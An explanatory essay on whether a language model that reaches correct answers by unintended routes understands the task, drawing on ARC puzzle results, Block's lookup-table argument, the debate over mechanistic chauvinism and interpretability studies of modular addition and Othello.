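# Does correct behaviour show understanding when a model gets there by an unintended route?

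## What is an unintended route to a correct answer?

Large language models learn to predict what text comes next by training on very large collections of text. Companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Users and developers mostly judge these models by their output, but a correct output does not show how the model arrived at it. Sometimes the model has relied on a rule or cue that nobody who set the task had in mind. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model has understood the task.

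In one puzzle, a solver sees a few examples in which a strip of coloured squares turns into a single square, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new strip. The intended rule is to output the middle colour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that people and AI models gave for puzzles of this kind. One person wrote, roughly, "select the middle colour". OpenAI's o3 gave an equivalent rule, which was to return the item at the halfway position in the list. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 said to find the values that occur least often, sort them from low to high, and return the second smallest (or, if only one value qualifies, that one). This rule fits all the examples, and Claude's answer to the test strip was correct.

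### Coloured grids that arrive as numbers

Sorting colours from low to high makes sense only once one knows how the model receives the puzzle. The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC task has a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids as demonstrations, plus a test grid with only the "before". The solver has to infer the rule from the demonstrations and produce the missing grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet wanted the tasks to require only knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early, such as that a scene divides into objects, that one small quantity can exceed another, and that shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another.

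The middle-colour puzzle comes from a later, easier set in the same format. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose sixteen concepts, including "center", "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten tasks for each. They worried that solving one counting puzzle in the original corpus does not show that the solver can count, since another strategy might have worked on that grid.

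People see these grids as pictures. Language models usually get them as text, with a digit for each colour: 0 for black, 1 for blue, 4 for yellow, 8 for cyan and so on. The designers attached no meaning to which colour got which digit, but digits, unlike colours, can be larger or smaller than one another, and odd or even. A model that receives a strip as digits therefore also receives an ordering that a person looking at the picture doesn't see.

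An invented strip of blue, yellow and cyan squares reaches the model as 1 4 8. The middle colour is yellow. Claude's rule also gives yellow, because each value occurs once, so all three tie for least frequent, and the second smallest is 4. If the first two squares are swapped, the strip becomes 4 1 8 and the middle colour is blue, but Claude's rule still gives yellow. With three different colours, the two rules agree only when the middle square has the middle number. Renumbering the colours can also break the agreement. If yellow had the code 9, the original strip would be 1 9 8 and Claude's rule would give cyan, although the picture would look the same to a person.

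### Intended and unintended routes

A route is the rule, cue or procedure by which a system gets from an input to its output. The intended route is the one that whoever designed the task or gave the instruction meant the system to take. An unintended route is any other route that gives the intended output on the cases at hand.

Beger and colleagues label a rule correct-unintended if it fits every demonstration but misses the abstraction the designers had in mind, and they explicitly do not count such rules as incorrect. A rule can count as intended even if its wording differs from the designers'. For example, they accepted o3's rule about list positions as the intended one, because the position halfway along a list is its middle.

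Whether a route is intended also depends on who set the task. The second smallest of three different numbers is the median, which is one kind of middle. If a statistics teacher had written the strips to illustrate medians, Claude's rule would have been close to the intended one, and "pick the square in the centre" would have been the shortcut.

A model could state one rule and compute its answer by another, so the rule it writes down is only evidence of its route. The discussion below takes Claude's stated rule at face value, as a clear example of an unintended route.

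### Luck, narrow rules and different methods

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against taking benchmark scores at face value, because models can be "right for the wrong reasons". People use this phrase for situations that have rather little in common.

Sometimes a correct answer is a lucky guess, meaning that nothing about the route favours the right output over a wrong one. Something close to this happened with a ConceptARC puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. Its demonstrations left only two plausible outputs, a cyan line along the top or a cyan line on the right, and the orientation of the coloured pieces determined which was correct. The rule o3 gave depended instead on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Beger and colleagues point out that such a rule will be right roughly half the time.

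A narrow rule, by contrast, works for a reason, but one that holds only in some cases. In another puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 measured how densely each colour filled the smallest rectangle around it and picked the least dense. This rule has some basis, because a shape with others on top of it shows fewer of its own cells. It fits the demonstrations and would have given the right answer on that task's other test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered, or if the top shape were thin and straggling. Claude's middle-colour rule is narrow in the same way.

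Some methods differ from the intended one but are just as reliable. Suppose a teacher sets the question "does 9 divide 4,338?" as practice in long division. A pupil instead adds the digits, gets 18, sees that 9 divides 18, and answers yes. The teacher did not intend that route, but it gives the right answer for every whole number. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give a similar example with two imaginary models that do addition. One has memorised a table of sums and cannot answer any sum outside it. The other has learned a general procedure that differs from the human one. They would deny that the first model is competent at addition, but see no reason to deny that the second is.

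These cases support different predictions. A lucky guess gives no reason to expect success next time. A narrow rule will keep succeeding until the coincidence it relies on no longer holds, and someone who knows the rule can predict where that will happen. A fully general method will not fail, or if it does, the cause will not be that it was unintended.

It can be hard to tell whether an unintended rule is a narrow shortcut or a different method that is just as general. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed deleting any magenta cell that touches a black region connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this rule as correct-unintended, treating it as a proxy for containment. But checking whether an empty region connects to the edge is a good general test of whether it lies outside a closed outline. Gemini's version is narrow because it checks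 only each cell's immediate neighbours, so it would leave the core of a thick magenta block in place. With that fixed, the rule would be a strong candidate for an equally general method. We therefore can't predict whether a model will fail from the label correct-unintended alone.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists use the terms "performance" and "competence" to distinguish a right answer from the ability it suggests. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They illustrate the gap with two students. Performance overstates the competence of a student who scores well on a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and understates that of a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

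Unintended routes mostly raise the cheating student's problem, but a model can also work out the right rule and still be marked wrong. It may work out that the rule is "output the middle colour" and then return its answer in the wrong format, or miscopy a cell in a larger grid, and a marker who looks only at outputs will record a failure. Millière and Buckner call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn the conclusion it supports.

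"Competence" can mean the capacity to meet a standard of success. Beger and colleagues use it in a more demanding sense, for the general ability that a test's designers set out to measure, which for ConceptARC is humanlike abstract reasoning. The pupil who adds digits can answer every question about divisibility by 9, and so is competent in the first sense. But if the teacher set out to measure long division, the pupil has shown no competence in the second sense. Both usages are legitimate, but the first is more useful for thinking about unintended routes because it does not make an unfamiliar method fall short by definition.

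### Accord with an instruction, and following it

An instruction states the rule, whereas the solver of a puzzle has to find it. With instructions, another distinction becomes important, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* illustrates half of this distinction with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Continuing the series with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule "add 2", and continuing it with 13, 19, 20 does not. Accord is a relation between the rule and the numbers themselves, so numbers from a random number generator could accord with the rule too.

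Following a rule takes more than acting in accord with it. PhilPapers' *Rule-following* summarises Wittgenstein as using "rule" for something that actions can accord with or not, and that a person can also grasp. Grasping the rule can help to produce and explain what the person does. Wittgenstein's examples include requests and orders. Suppose a host says "please close the window" to a guest who knows no English, and the guest closes it because of a draught. The guest's action accords with the request, but the guest has not followed it, because the request played no part in bringing the action about. A person can also be following a rule and fail to act in accord with it, as when someone adding 2 each time loses concentration and writes 15 after 12.

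Suppose a user explicitly tells a model to output the middle colour, and the model returns the second-smallest code. The instruction had some effect, since without it the model would have produced no answer. But the positional meaning of "middle" played no part in the selection of yellow over blue. The output clearly accords with the instruction, but the model seems to follow it only partially, if at all.

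### Three senses of "understanding"

Whether reaching a correct answer by an unintended route counts against understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the word has no agreed definition. People who argue about unintended routes use it in at least three senses, and a conclusion about one sense may not hold for the others.

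Understanding can mean **being able to use a concept across cases**, which is what Moskvichev and colleagues test for. In their puzzles on sameness, the solver has to find matching shapes in one task, find lines with the same orientation in another, and judge whether the two halves of a grid are identical in a third. They argue that a solver who succeeds at most or all of these tasks probably has the concept. This sense of understanding has roots in Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, which suggests that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different contexts.

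Successful use might itself be understanding, or it might be a sign of something inside the system. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, show why the difference matters with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. Someone who thinks test scores constitute understanding will favour the table, while someone who thinks scores are only indirect evidence may favour the formula, since it represents how distance depends on time. But only the formula gives an answer for a time that is missing from the table, so even a person who cares only about behaviour can prefer it, provided that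 the behaviour includes new cases.

Much of the philosophical literature on understanding is about **grasping why an answer is right**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces this idea to Aristotle, who on one reading held that truly understanding a thing requires grasping its cause or explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject matter, such as politics. The first kind is the one that matters for single answers. One test of it, which Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher James Woodward, is whether someone can answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?"

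The pupil who adds digits shows that a person can have the first kind of understanding without this one. The trick works because 10, 100, 1,000 and every higher power of ten leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder. A pupil can use the trick without error and not know why it works.

**Grasping what a speaker meant.** Speaker meaning is what a person intends to get across, which may differ from what the words literally say. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes one approach in the philosophy of language that explains meaning first and then treats understanding as correctly recovering it. A manager who says "send this to everyone" about a team memo means everyone on the team. An assistant, human or artificial, might take "everyone" to mean every address on file. If the file contains only the team, the memo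 reaches exactly the right people even though the assistant has misunderstood the manager. In harder examples, known as Loar cases, the listener even identifies the right thing as the speaker's topic and still seems to have missed the point.

### The question in each sense

The test for using a concept is whether the route that gave the intended output on the cases at hand also gives it on all the other cases the concept covers. If Claude used the rule it stated, its route fails this test for the middle colour, because the rule gives the wrong output on the strip 4 1 8. The argument is about whether a route that passes the test could still be discounted because of how it works internally.

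To grasp the reasons for an output, a system must grasp what makes the output right. Yellow is right because of its position in the strip. A system that grasps this can tell how the right answer would change if the squares changed places, and that renumbering the colours would not change it.

When a system has to understand what a speaker meant, the question is whether it has identified what the speaker intended, and whether it must also have done so in the way the speaker was counting on.

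## Could two systems always behave alike and only one understand?

Claude's rule for the middle colour gives the wrong answer on the strip 4 1 8, so a tester can detect the error without looking inside the model. Suppose instead that a system gives the intended output on every case, including cases nobody will ever try. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued that the way the system produces its outputs could still mean that it isn't intelligent, though many philosophers have thought that the right outputs would be enough. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. His argument bears on understanding too, because a system without any thought or reason would not understand what people told it.

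### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant. The interrogator may bring up any subject, from sonnets to chess.

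Turing treated success at the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He accepted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and so imitate a person badly, but he said this possibility need not trouble us if a machine did play the game well.

Turing also had an answer to the worry about memorised replies. Examiners use a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical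 winter's day. Each question takes the candidate further from anything it could have prepared. We would normally conclude, without examining their brain, that a person who kept answering like this understood the poem.

### Block's repaired version

Block thought the Turing test needed repairs before it was worth refuting, mainly because it relied on a judge. A sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one might accept a machine with no intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

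Block therefore removed the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. On this revised view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The capacity must cover questions that an interrogator might have asked but didn't, so passing once by luck is not enough.

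Behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, faces three standard objections. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't mind owing a favour in return, so the desire can't be defined by a pattern of behaviour alone. Hilary Putnam imagined people who never show the pain they feel, and perfect actors who only pretend to be in pain. Finally, paralysed people can be in pain without being able to react.

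These objections work well against a behavioural account of pain, but they don't refute the repaired account of intelligence. A paralysed person still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and so does someone who is playing dumb. A perfect actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent, on any subject and for as long as anyone asks, would seem to take intelligence. Block could think of no combination of other mental states that would make it possible without intelligence. To refute the repaired account, he needed a system that had the full capacity to reply sensibly but no intelligence.

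### The machine that stores every conversation

His argument runs as follows.

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. In some of these, one party's replies are all sensible. A very large team with enough time could in principle list every such conversation.
3. A simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
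4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types during the hour. By the repaired definition, it is intelligent.
5. But the machine is not intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Block's conclusion, which he calls psychologism, is that two systems could be alike in everything they do or would have done given different inputs, while only one of them was intelligent. He admits that the six steps don't fully establish this, because a machine that always replies sensibly need not reply as any actual person would. To fill the gap, he has the programmers use a psychological theory of his Aunt Bertha to work out and store the replies she would give. For an hour, the machine then answers every possible remark as she would.

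The machine would also pass Turing's viva, because the team has written a reply to the point about Christmas and to every other point an examiner could type. The stored replies include good answers to "why is that right?" and "what if the squares had changed places?" Testing for a grasp of reasons would therefore reveal no more about this machine than testing only for correct use of a concept.

The fifth step is the one that needs defending. Block defends it by tracing the machine's cleverness to its programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block also mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese but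 understands only English.

Block says in a footnote that if the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, he thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. He therefore denies that the machine is unintelligent because its replies are second-hand, which is what these examples suggest, since they all involve borrowing. Jones and the pun thus give less support to step five than they first seemed to. The step rests mainly on the intuition that looking up a stored reply is too simple a process to count as thinking. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this intuition as the consensus among philosophers.

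In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment published a year earlier, a person who knows no Chinese gives good replies in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle argued that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding, whereas Block argued only that behaviour is not enough, and he thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent.

### The Martians

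Block uses a story about Martians to answer the worry that psychologism is a prejudice in favour of minds that work like ours. We meet the Martians, learn their language, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in each other's journals. Their behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Then psychologists from the two planets compare their findings and discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours.

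Block describes the difference as one between engineering options. Someone designing a machine to draw conclusions from English sentences could give it rules of inference that apply directly to English. Or the machine could first translate each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. If humans and Martians differed through a series of such choices, Block says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent. So he rejects mechanistic chauvinism, which treats a difference from the human method as proof that a competence is not real.

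His position is consistent because psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing as a source of intelligent behaviour, without requiring that all intelligent behaviour come from the same kind.

Block says the Martians have a "richness" of processing that the machine lacks, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles to learning and solving problems. He admits that he can't say much more, but he thinks he doesn't have to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is a fair defence of his refutation, but it leaves us with no way to judge a system that is neither a stored list nor a Martian.

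### Impossible size and limited time

The list of conversations would be extremely long. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Because the repaired view is a claim about what intelligence is, a single coherent counterexample refutes it, whether or not anyone could build the machine. This seems right, but it may not refute Turing's view. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing told a radio audience in 1952 that his question was not the same as whether machines think, only "near enough" for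 the purpose. If Turing meant that any machine we could actually meet would have to think to pass, a machine that cannot exist is not a counterexample to his claim.

Other critics object that the programmers have to know how long the test will last, whereas a person doesn't seem to have a built-in time limit. Block replies that people die, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. One could reply that people could continue indefinitely if not for death, boredom and limited memory. That reply relies on separating the mechanism for language from those for memory and motivation, and a behaviourist isn't supposed to appeal to mental mechanisms.

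### Is the fault in the behaviour after all?

Michael Dummett, a philosopher of language whom Block quotes as an opponent, also wrote about a Martian. He held that if a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of how the language works as we would a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were "entirely different". On this view, processing matters only through its effects on what a system does or would do.

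Dummett and Block agree about the Martians but disagree about the stored list. Someone who shares Dummett's view can either accept that the list-searching machine understands, which few people find believable, or deny that it really behaves like a speaker.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but he thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. The man says the words but isn't declaring his own love. Likewise, the machine gives only the answers its programmers told it to give. Ben-Yami concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism, and he cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

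This reply depends on a broad notion of behaviour. The suitor's words could match a sincere lover's exactly, so the difference must lie in where the words come from. If that counts as part of behaviour, then Aunt Bertha and the machine never behaved alike, and Block's example fails. But a tester who has only a transcript still can't tell them apart, because the transcripts are identical. The accidental machine is also a problem for Ben-Yami's comparison, since nobody is whispering to it. He would need some other reason for saying that its behaviour falls short.

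McDermott challenges the verdict itself. Suppose scientists write a program that models a person's thinking and can hold a conversation. The program can pass through only a finite number of states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could work out its reply to every possible sequence of remarks and store the results in a table, without anyone composing the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program, and argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

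However, working out answers in advance may preserve only the results of thinking. A printed multiplication table doesn't multiply, even though someone had to multiply to produce it. McDermott asks us to consider the whole table, not just the simple program that searches it, because positions in the table correspond to states the original program would have been in. But if the table stores only replies, it leaves out the steps that led to them, and those steps are what Block would count as richness. McDermott's argument doesn't establish that the table thinks, but it does suggest that the comparison with a toaster is too hasty.

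### No real model is a complete table

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens, about the length of an ordinary sentence. If a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, could somehow store a whole string in each parameter, it would hold 10¹² strings, or one in every 10⁸² of the possible ones.

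Most of those strings are gibberish, but even without them the table would be too large to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, a figure Block chose arbitrarily, there are 10³⁰ pairs of sentences. McDermott estimated that a judge could send about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn of up to 500 characters, using mostly common words. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and the Planck length is far smaller than any particle that physicists have measured. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) defends Turing's test on the ground that no memorising machine could pass it.

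A real model that handles far more inputs than it could store must work out some of its answers from smaller pieces, though it may still recall others. Millière and Buckner note that networks of this general type can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. A model may likewise reproduce the answer to an exam question that was in its training text. They therefore propose treating the lookup table as a null hypothesis until evidence rules it out. They argue that models' ability to blend learned patterns into new text does rule it out as a complete account. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) mentions a model that learned the board game Othello with a quarter of the possible games missing from its training, and played just as well in the missing quarter.

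In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) likewise argues that models depend partly on internal representations. These are states that carry information about some feature and that the system uses to deal with that feature reliably. He leaves open whether relying on them amounts to understanding, so being more than a lookup table is a fairly weak requirement.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, still applies Block's conclusion directly to today's systems, arguing that a system that reasons and one that memorises a table can give identical outputs, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. This is true of a complete table. But a memorising system that fits inside a computer has gaps, and a question that falls into one will distinguish it from a system that reasons. Testers can ask only a finite number of questions and may miss the gaps, but that is a practical limit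 on testing, not the identical behaviour Block described.

### What is left of the argument

For a small enough task, it is easy to build a table of every correct answer. One program for noughts and crosses could store the best move for each of the few thousand positions. Another could work out its move by looking ahead for lines to complete or block. If both broke ties in the same way, they would play identically in every game. If only the second understands noughts and crosses, then understanding depends on the route a program takes to its moves, even when its play cannot reveal that route.

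A follower of Dummett would answer that a player who understands lines and blocking can also cope with a larger board, which the table doesn't cover. The two programs then differ in what they can do, if we count more than the original game. Block ruled out this answer by imagining a machine that stores replies to everything anyone could say, but storing all those replies also makes the machine impossible to build. His argument is therefore strong against defining understanding in terms of behaviour, but it gives much less reason to distrust a real model that keeps succeeding as testers widen the range of cases.

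It also gives us no way to tell which routes to distrust. We could exclude the table by requiring intelligent systems to avoid methods whose demands grow explosively as the task gets longer. Block replies that anyone who sets a requirement on methods has already conceded psychologism, and that people might fail this one too, if our own methods only postpone the explosion for long enough. He also imagines a robot that does whatever you would do, because its computer calculates the movements of every particle in your body. That computer stores no list of replies and need not face the explosion. Block thinks that it isn't intelligent either, but he says his case for this is incomplete, and he doubts that all such unintelligent systems share any interesting kind of processing.

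The pupil who adds digits to test for divisibility by 9 works out each answer instead of looking it up, so Block's verdict on the lookup table does not apply. A critic who argues that the pupil, or a model with an equally general method, lacks understanding would have to say what the method is missing.

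## Does a method unlike the human one count against understanding?

A critic might object that the model's method is nothing like ours. The pupil who adds digits at least uses a trick that other people know, whereas a model may reach its answers through steps that no person would take. Millière and Rathkopf think such objections rest on mechanistic chauvinism, the bias that Block rejected in his story about the Martians.

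### The charge and the criterion

The chauvinist takes a difference in method as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model performs at least as well as people. Millière and Rathkopf sum up this attitude as the belief that "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". Block couldn't say what separates a respectable unfamiliar process from a poor one, but in a 2025 draft of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf propose that competence should depend on the "generality and flexibility of the system's computations", not on a superficial resemblance to human cognition. Their abstract, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, still calls it a bias to dismiss a model's strategy because it differs from ours.

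The criterion concerns computations, so anyone who accepts it agrees with Block that inner processing matters. Millière and Rathkopf imagine two models that add numbers. The one that uses a memorised table fails the criterion, while the one that uses an unfamiliar general procedure meets it.

Some suspicion of strange methods is reasonable. We know a good deal about where long division goes wrong because generations of pupils have got it wrong. An unfamiliar method has no such history, which is a reason to check it more carefully. Suspicion becomes chauvinism when someone skips the check and concludes that the method is faulty because it is strange.

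Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition may seem the only sensible standard for judging models, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and models learn from text that humans wrote. They reply that researchers may use human abilities to guide their initial search, but should not treat them as conditions a model has to meet. If the definition of an ability included its physical basis in people, no computer could have that ability, and there would be nothing left to investigate. They therefore recommend comparing algorithms and ignoring hardware.

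### Adding by turning a dial

Some small networks learned to add by a general method that no school teaches. Their task was modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, which most people would work out by adding 8 and 7 to get 15, then subtracting 12.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. The researchers gave it sums with their answers, such as 55 + 71 = 13, but no rule. It soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000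 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". In this experiment it happened only when training included a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions over long lists of exceptions.

When the team took the network apart, they found that it added by combining angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. There is no need to take away 12, because going past the top of the dial has the same effect. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of its angle and combines two numbers by the school formulas for adding angles:

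cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

It then has to turn the combined angle back into a number. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, so the right answer scores 1. The trouble is that a cosine curve is almost flat near its peak, and the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as well. The network gets round this by doing the same sum on several dials that turn at different speeds. On a clock, a second dial that turns twice as fast separates 3 from its neighbours more sharply, but it can't tell 3 from 9. Adding the scores from both dials leaves 3 well ahead:

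| Candidate answer to 8 + 7 | Slow dial | Fast dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Nanda's network combined five speeds.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) gives evidence that the network was not using a lookup table, even though a complete table of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113 would be easy to store. The network trained on just 30% of those sums, and the researchers confirmed that the circuit mattered by disabling parts of it. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the network is competent at this kind of addition.

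The network was also competent for a while before its test scores showed it. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the general circuit formed while memorised answers were still interfering with it, and that accuracy on new sums recovered only after training had removed those answers. A tester who looked only at scores during that period would have concluded that the network couldn't add.

Methods unlike the human one can differ in how general they are. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes another geometric method of modular addition, nicknamed the pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial, finds that point's direction from the centre, and doubles the angle. For 8 and 7 the direction is 225°, and doubling it gives 450° again. For 9 and 3 the halfway point is the centre itself, which has no direction. Faster dials don't help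 on a 12-hour clock, because each of them puts either 9 and 3 opposite each other or 12 and 6 in the same place. The pizza method does work for every pair with a modulus of 113, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite. The clock method works for every pair with either modulus. Neither method resembles what people do, so comparing them with human methods could not have shown which was more reliable.

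### How closely should we look?

Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, has a similar mechanism, which Feucht and colleagues analysed and Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns the question into 8 + 6, gets 14, and converts 14 back into February. It adds with a group of just 28 neurons, which it also uses for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues had expected to find a cycle of twelve steps, since models are known to represent months that way. The model instead adds using cycles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

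How human the model's method seems depends on how much detail we describe it in. To find the month eight months after June, many people would also turn June into 6, add 8 and take away 12, but nobody consults six dials to add 8 and 6. Setting the hardware aside doesn't settle the matter, since we can describe the same algorithm in more or less detail. Anyone who counts unlikeness against understanding therefore has to choose a level of detail and explain why likeness matters at that level. Two people who work through a sum in the same steps may well differ in how their brains carry out those steps, and we don't usually conclude that one of them can't add.

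### Three kinds of understanding, and what each needs inside

Beckmann and Queloz try to say what a model must contain before we credit it with understanding. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

Conceptual understanding requires features. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network, usually a direction in the space of its possible activity, that responds to one thing under many descriptions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in different languages, and responded most strongly only to that bridge. A feature must also affect what the model does, so researchers tested this one by forcing it to ten times its normal maximum. When they then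 asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

**State-of-the-world understanding** requires connections between features that match the facts, such as a link from Michael Jordan to basketball. These facts may change as the model reads. A network trained on lists of Othello moves kept an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered the record of a disc, the network began producing moves that were legal only on the altered board.

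**Principled understanding** requires a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a procedure for a whole class of cases. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is modular addition, where a model switches from memorised sums to a compact procedure. They regard this change as a discovery of the principle behind the sums.

None of these requirements is that a model work the way humans do. Even so, part of Beckmann and Queloz's argument about Othello appeals to likeness to humans. Researchers could easily read the board off the network once they looked for "my" discs and "your" discs, which is how a player sees them. Beckmann and Queloz cite this as evidence against sceptics who expected a tangled record. A readable record makes it easier to establish what the network is doing. But if a tangled record supported the same range of legal moves, it would not count against the network by the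 generality criterion.

Wu objects less to these conclusions than to what readers might add to them. Someone with an accurate map can find a route that nobody has asked about, but may have no idea how to survey a new town. Questions about the old map would not reveal this, since map users and mapmakers can answer all of them equally well. Similarly, the circuit for modular addition shows that the network can apply a rule to new sums, but not whether it could work out a different operation from a few examples. Beckmann and Queloz already draw a similar line between "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed, and "fluid" understanding, which can handle a new principle on the spot, so Wu finds no mistake in their reasoning about addition.

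The distinction does show that Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is ambiguous. They mention generality and flexibility together, but Nanda's network is almost perfectly general within its task and has not been shown to do anything else. The network is flexible if that only means handling new sums. If flexibility means learning new kinds of sum, we would need further evidence that the network has it, and many people who add competently might not pass that test either.

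Wu also reports a criticism of the middle kind of understanding from Gupta and Pruthi (2025), who question whether a record of states and how one leads to another captures the insights that explain them. A system could track every disc on an Othello board without understanding why corners are worth holding.

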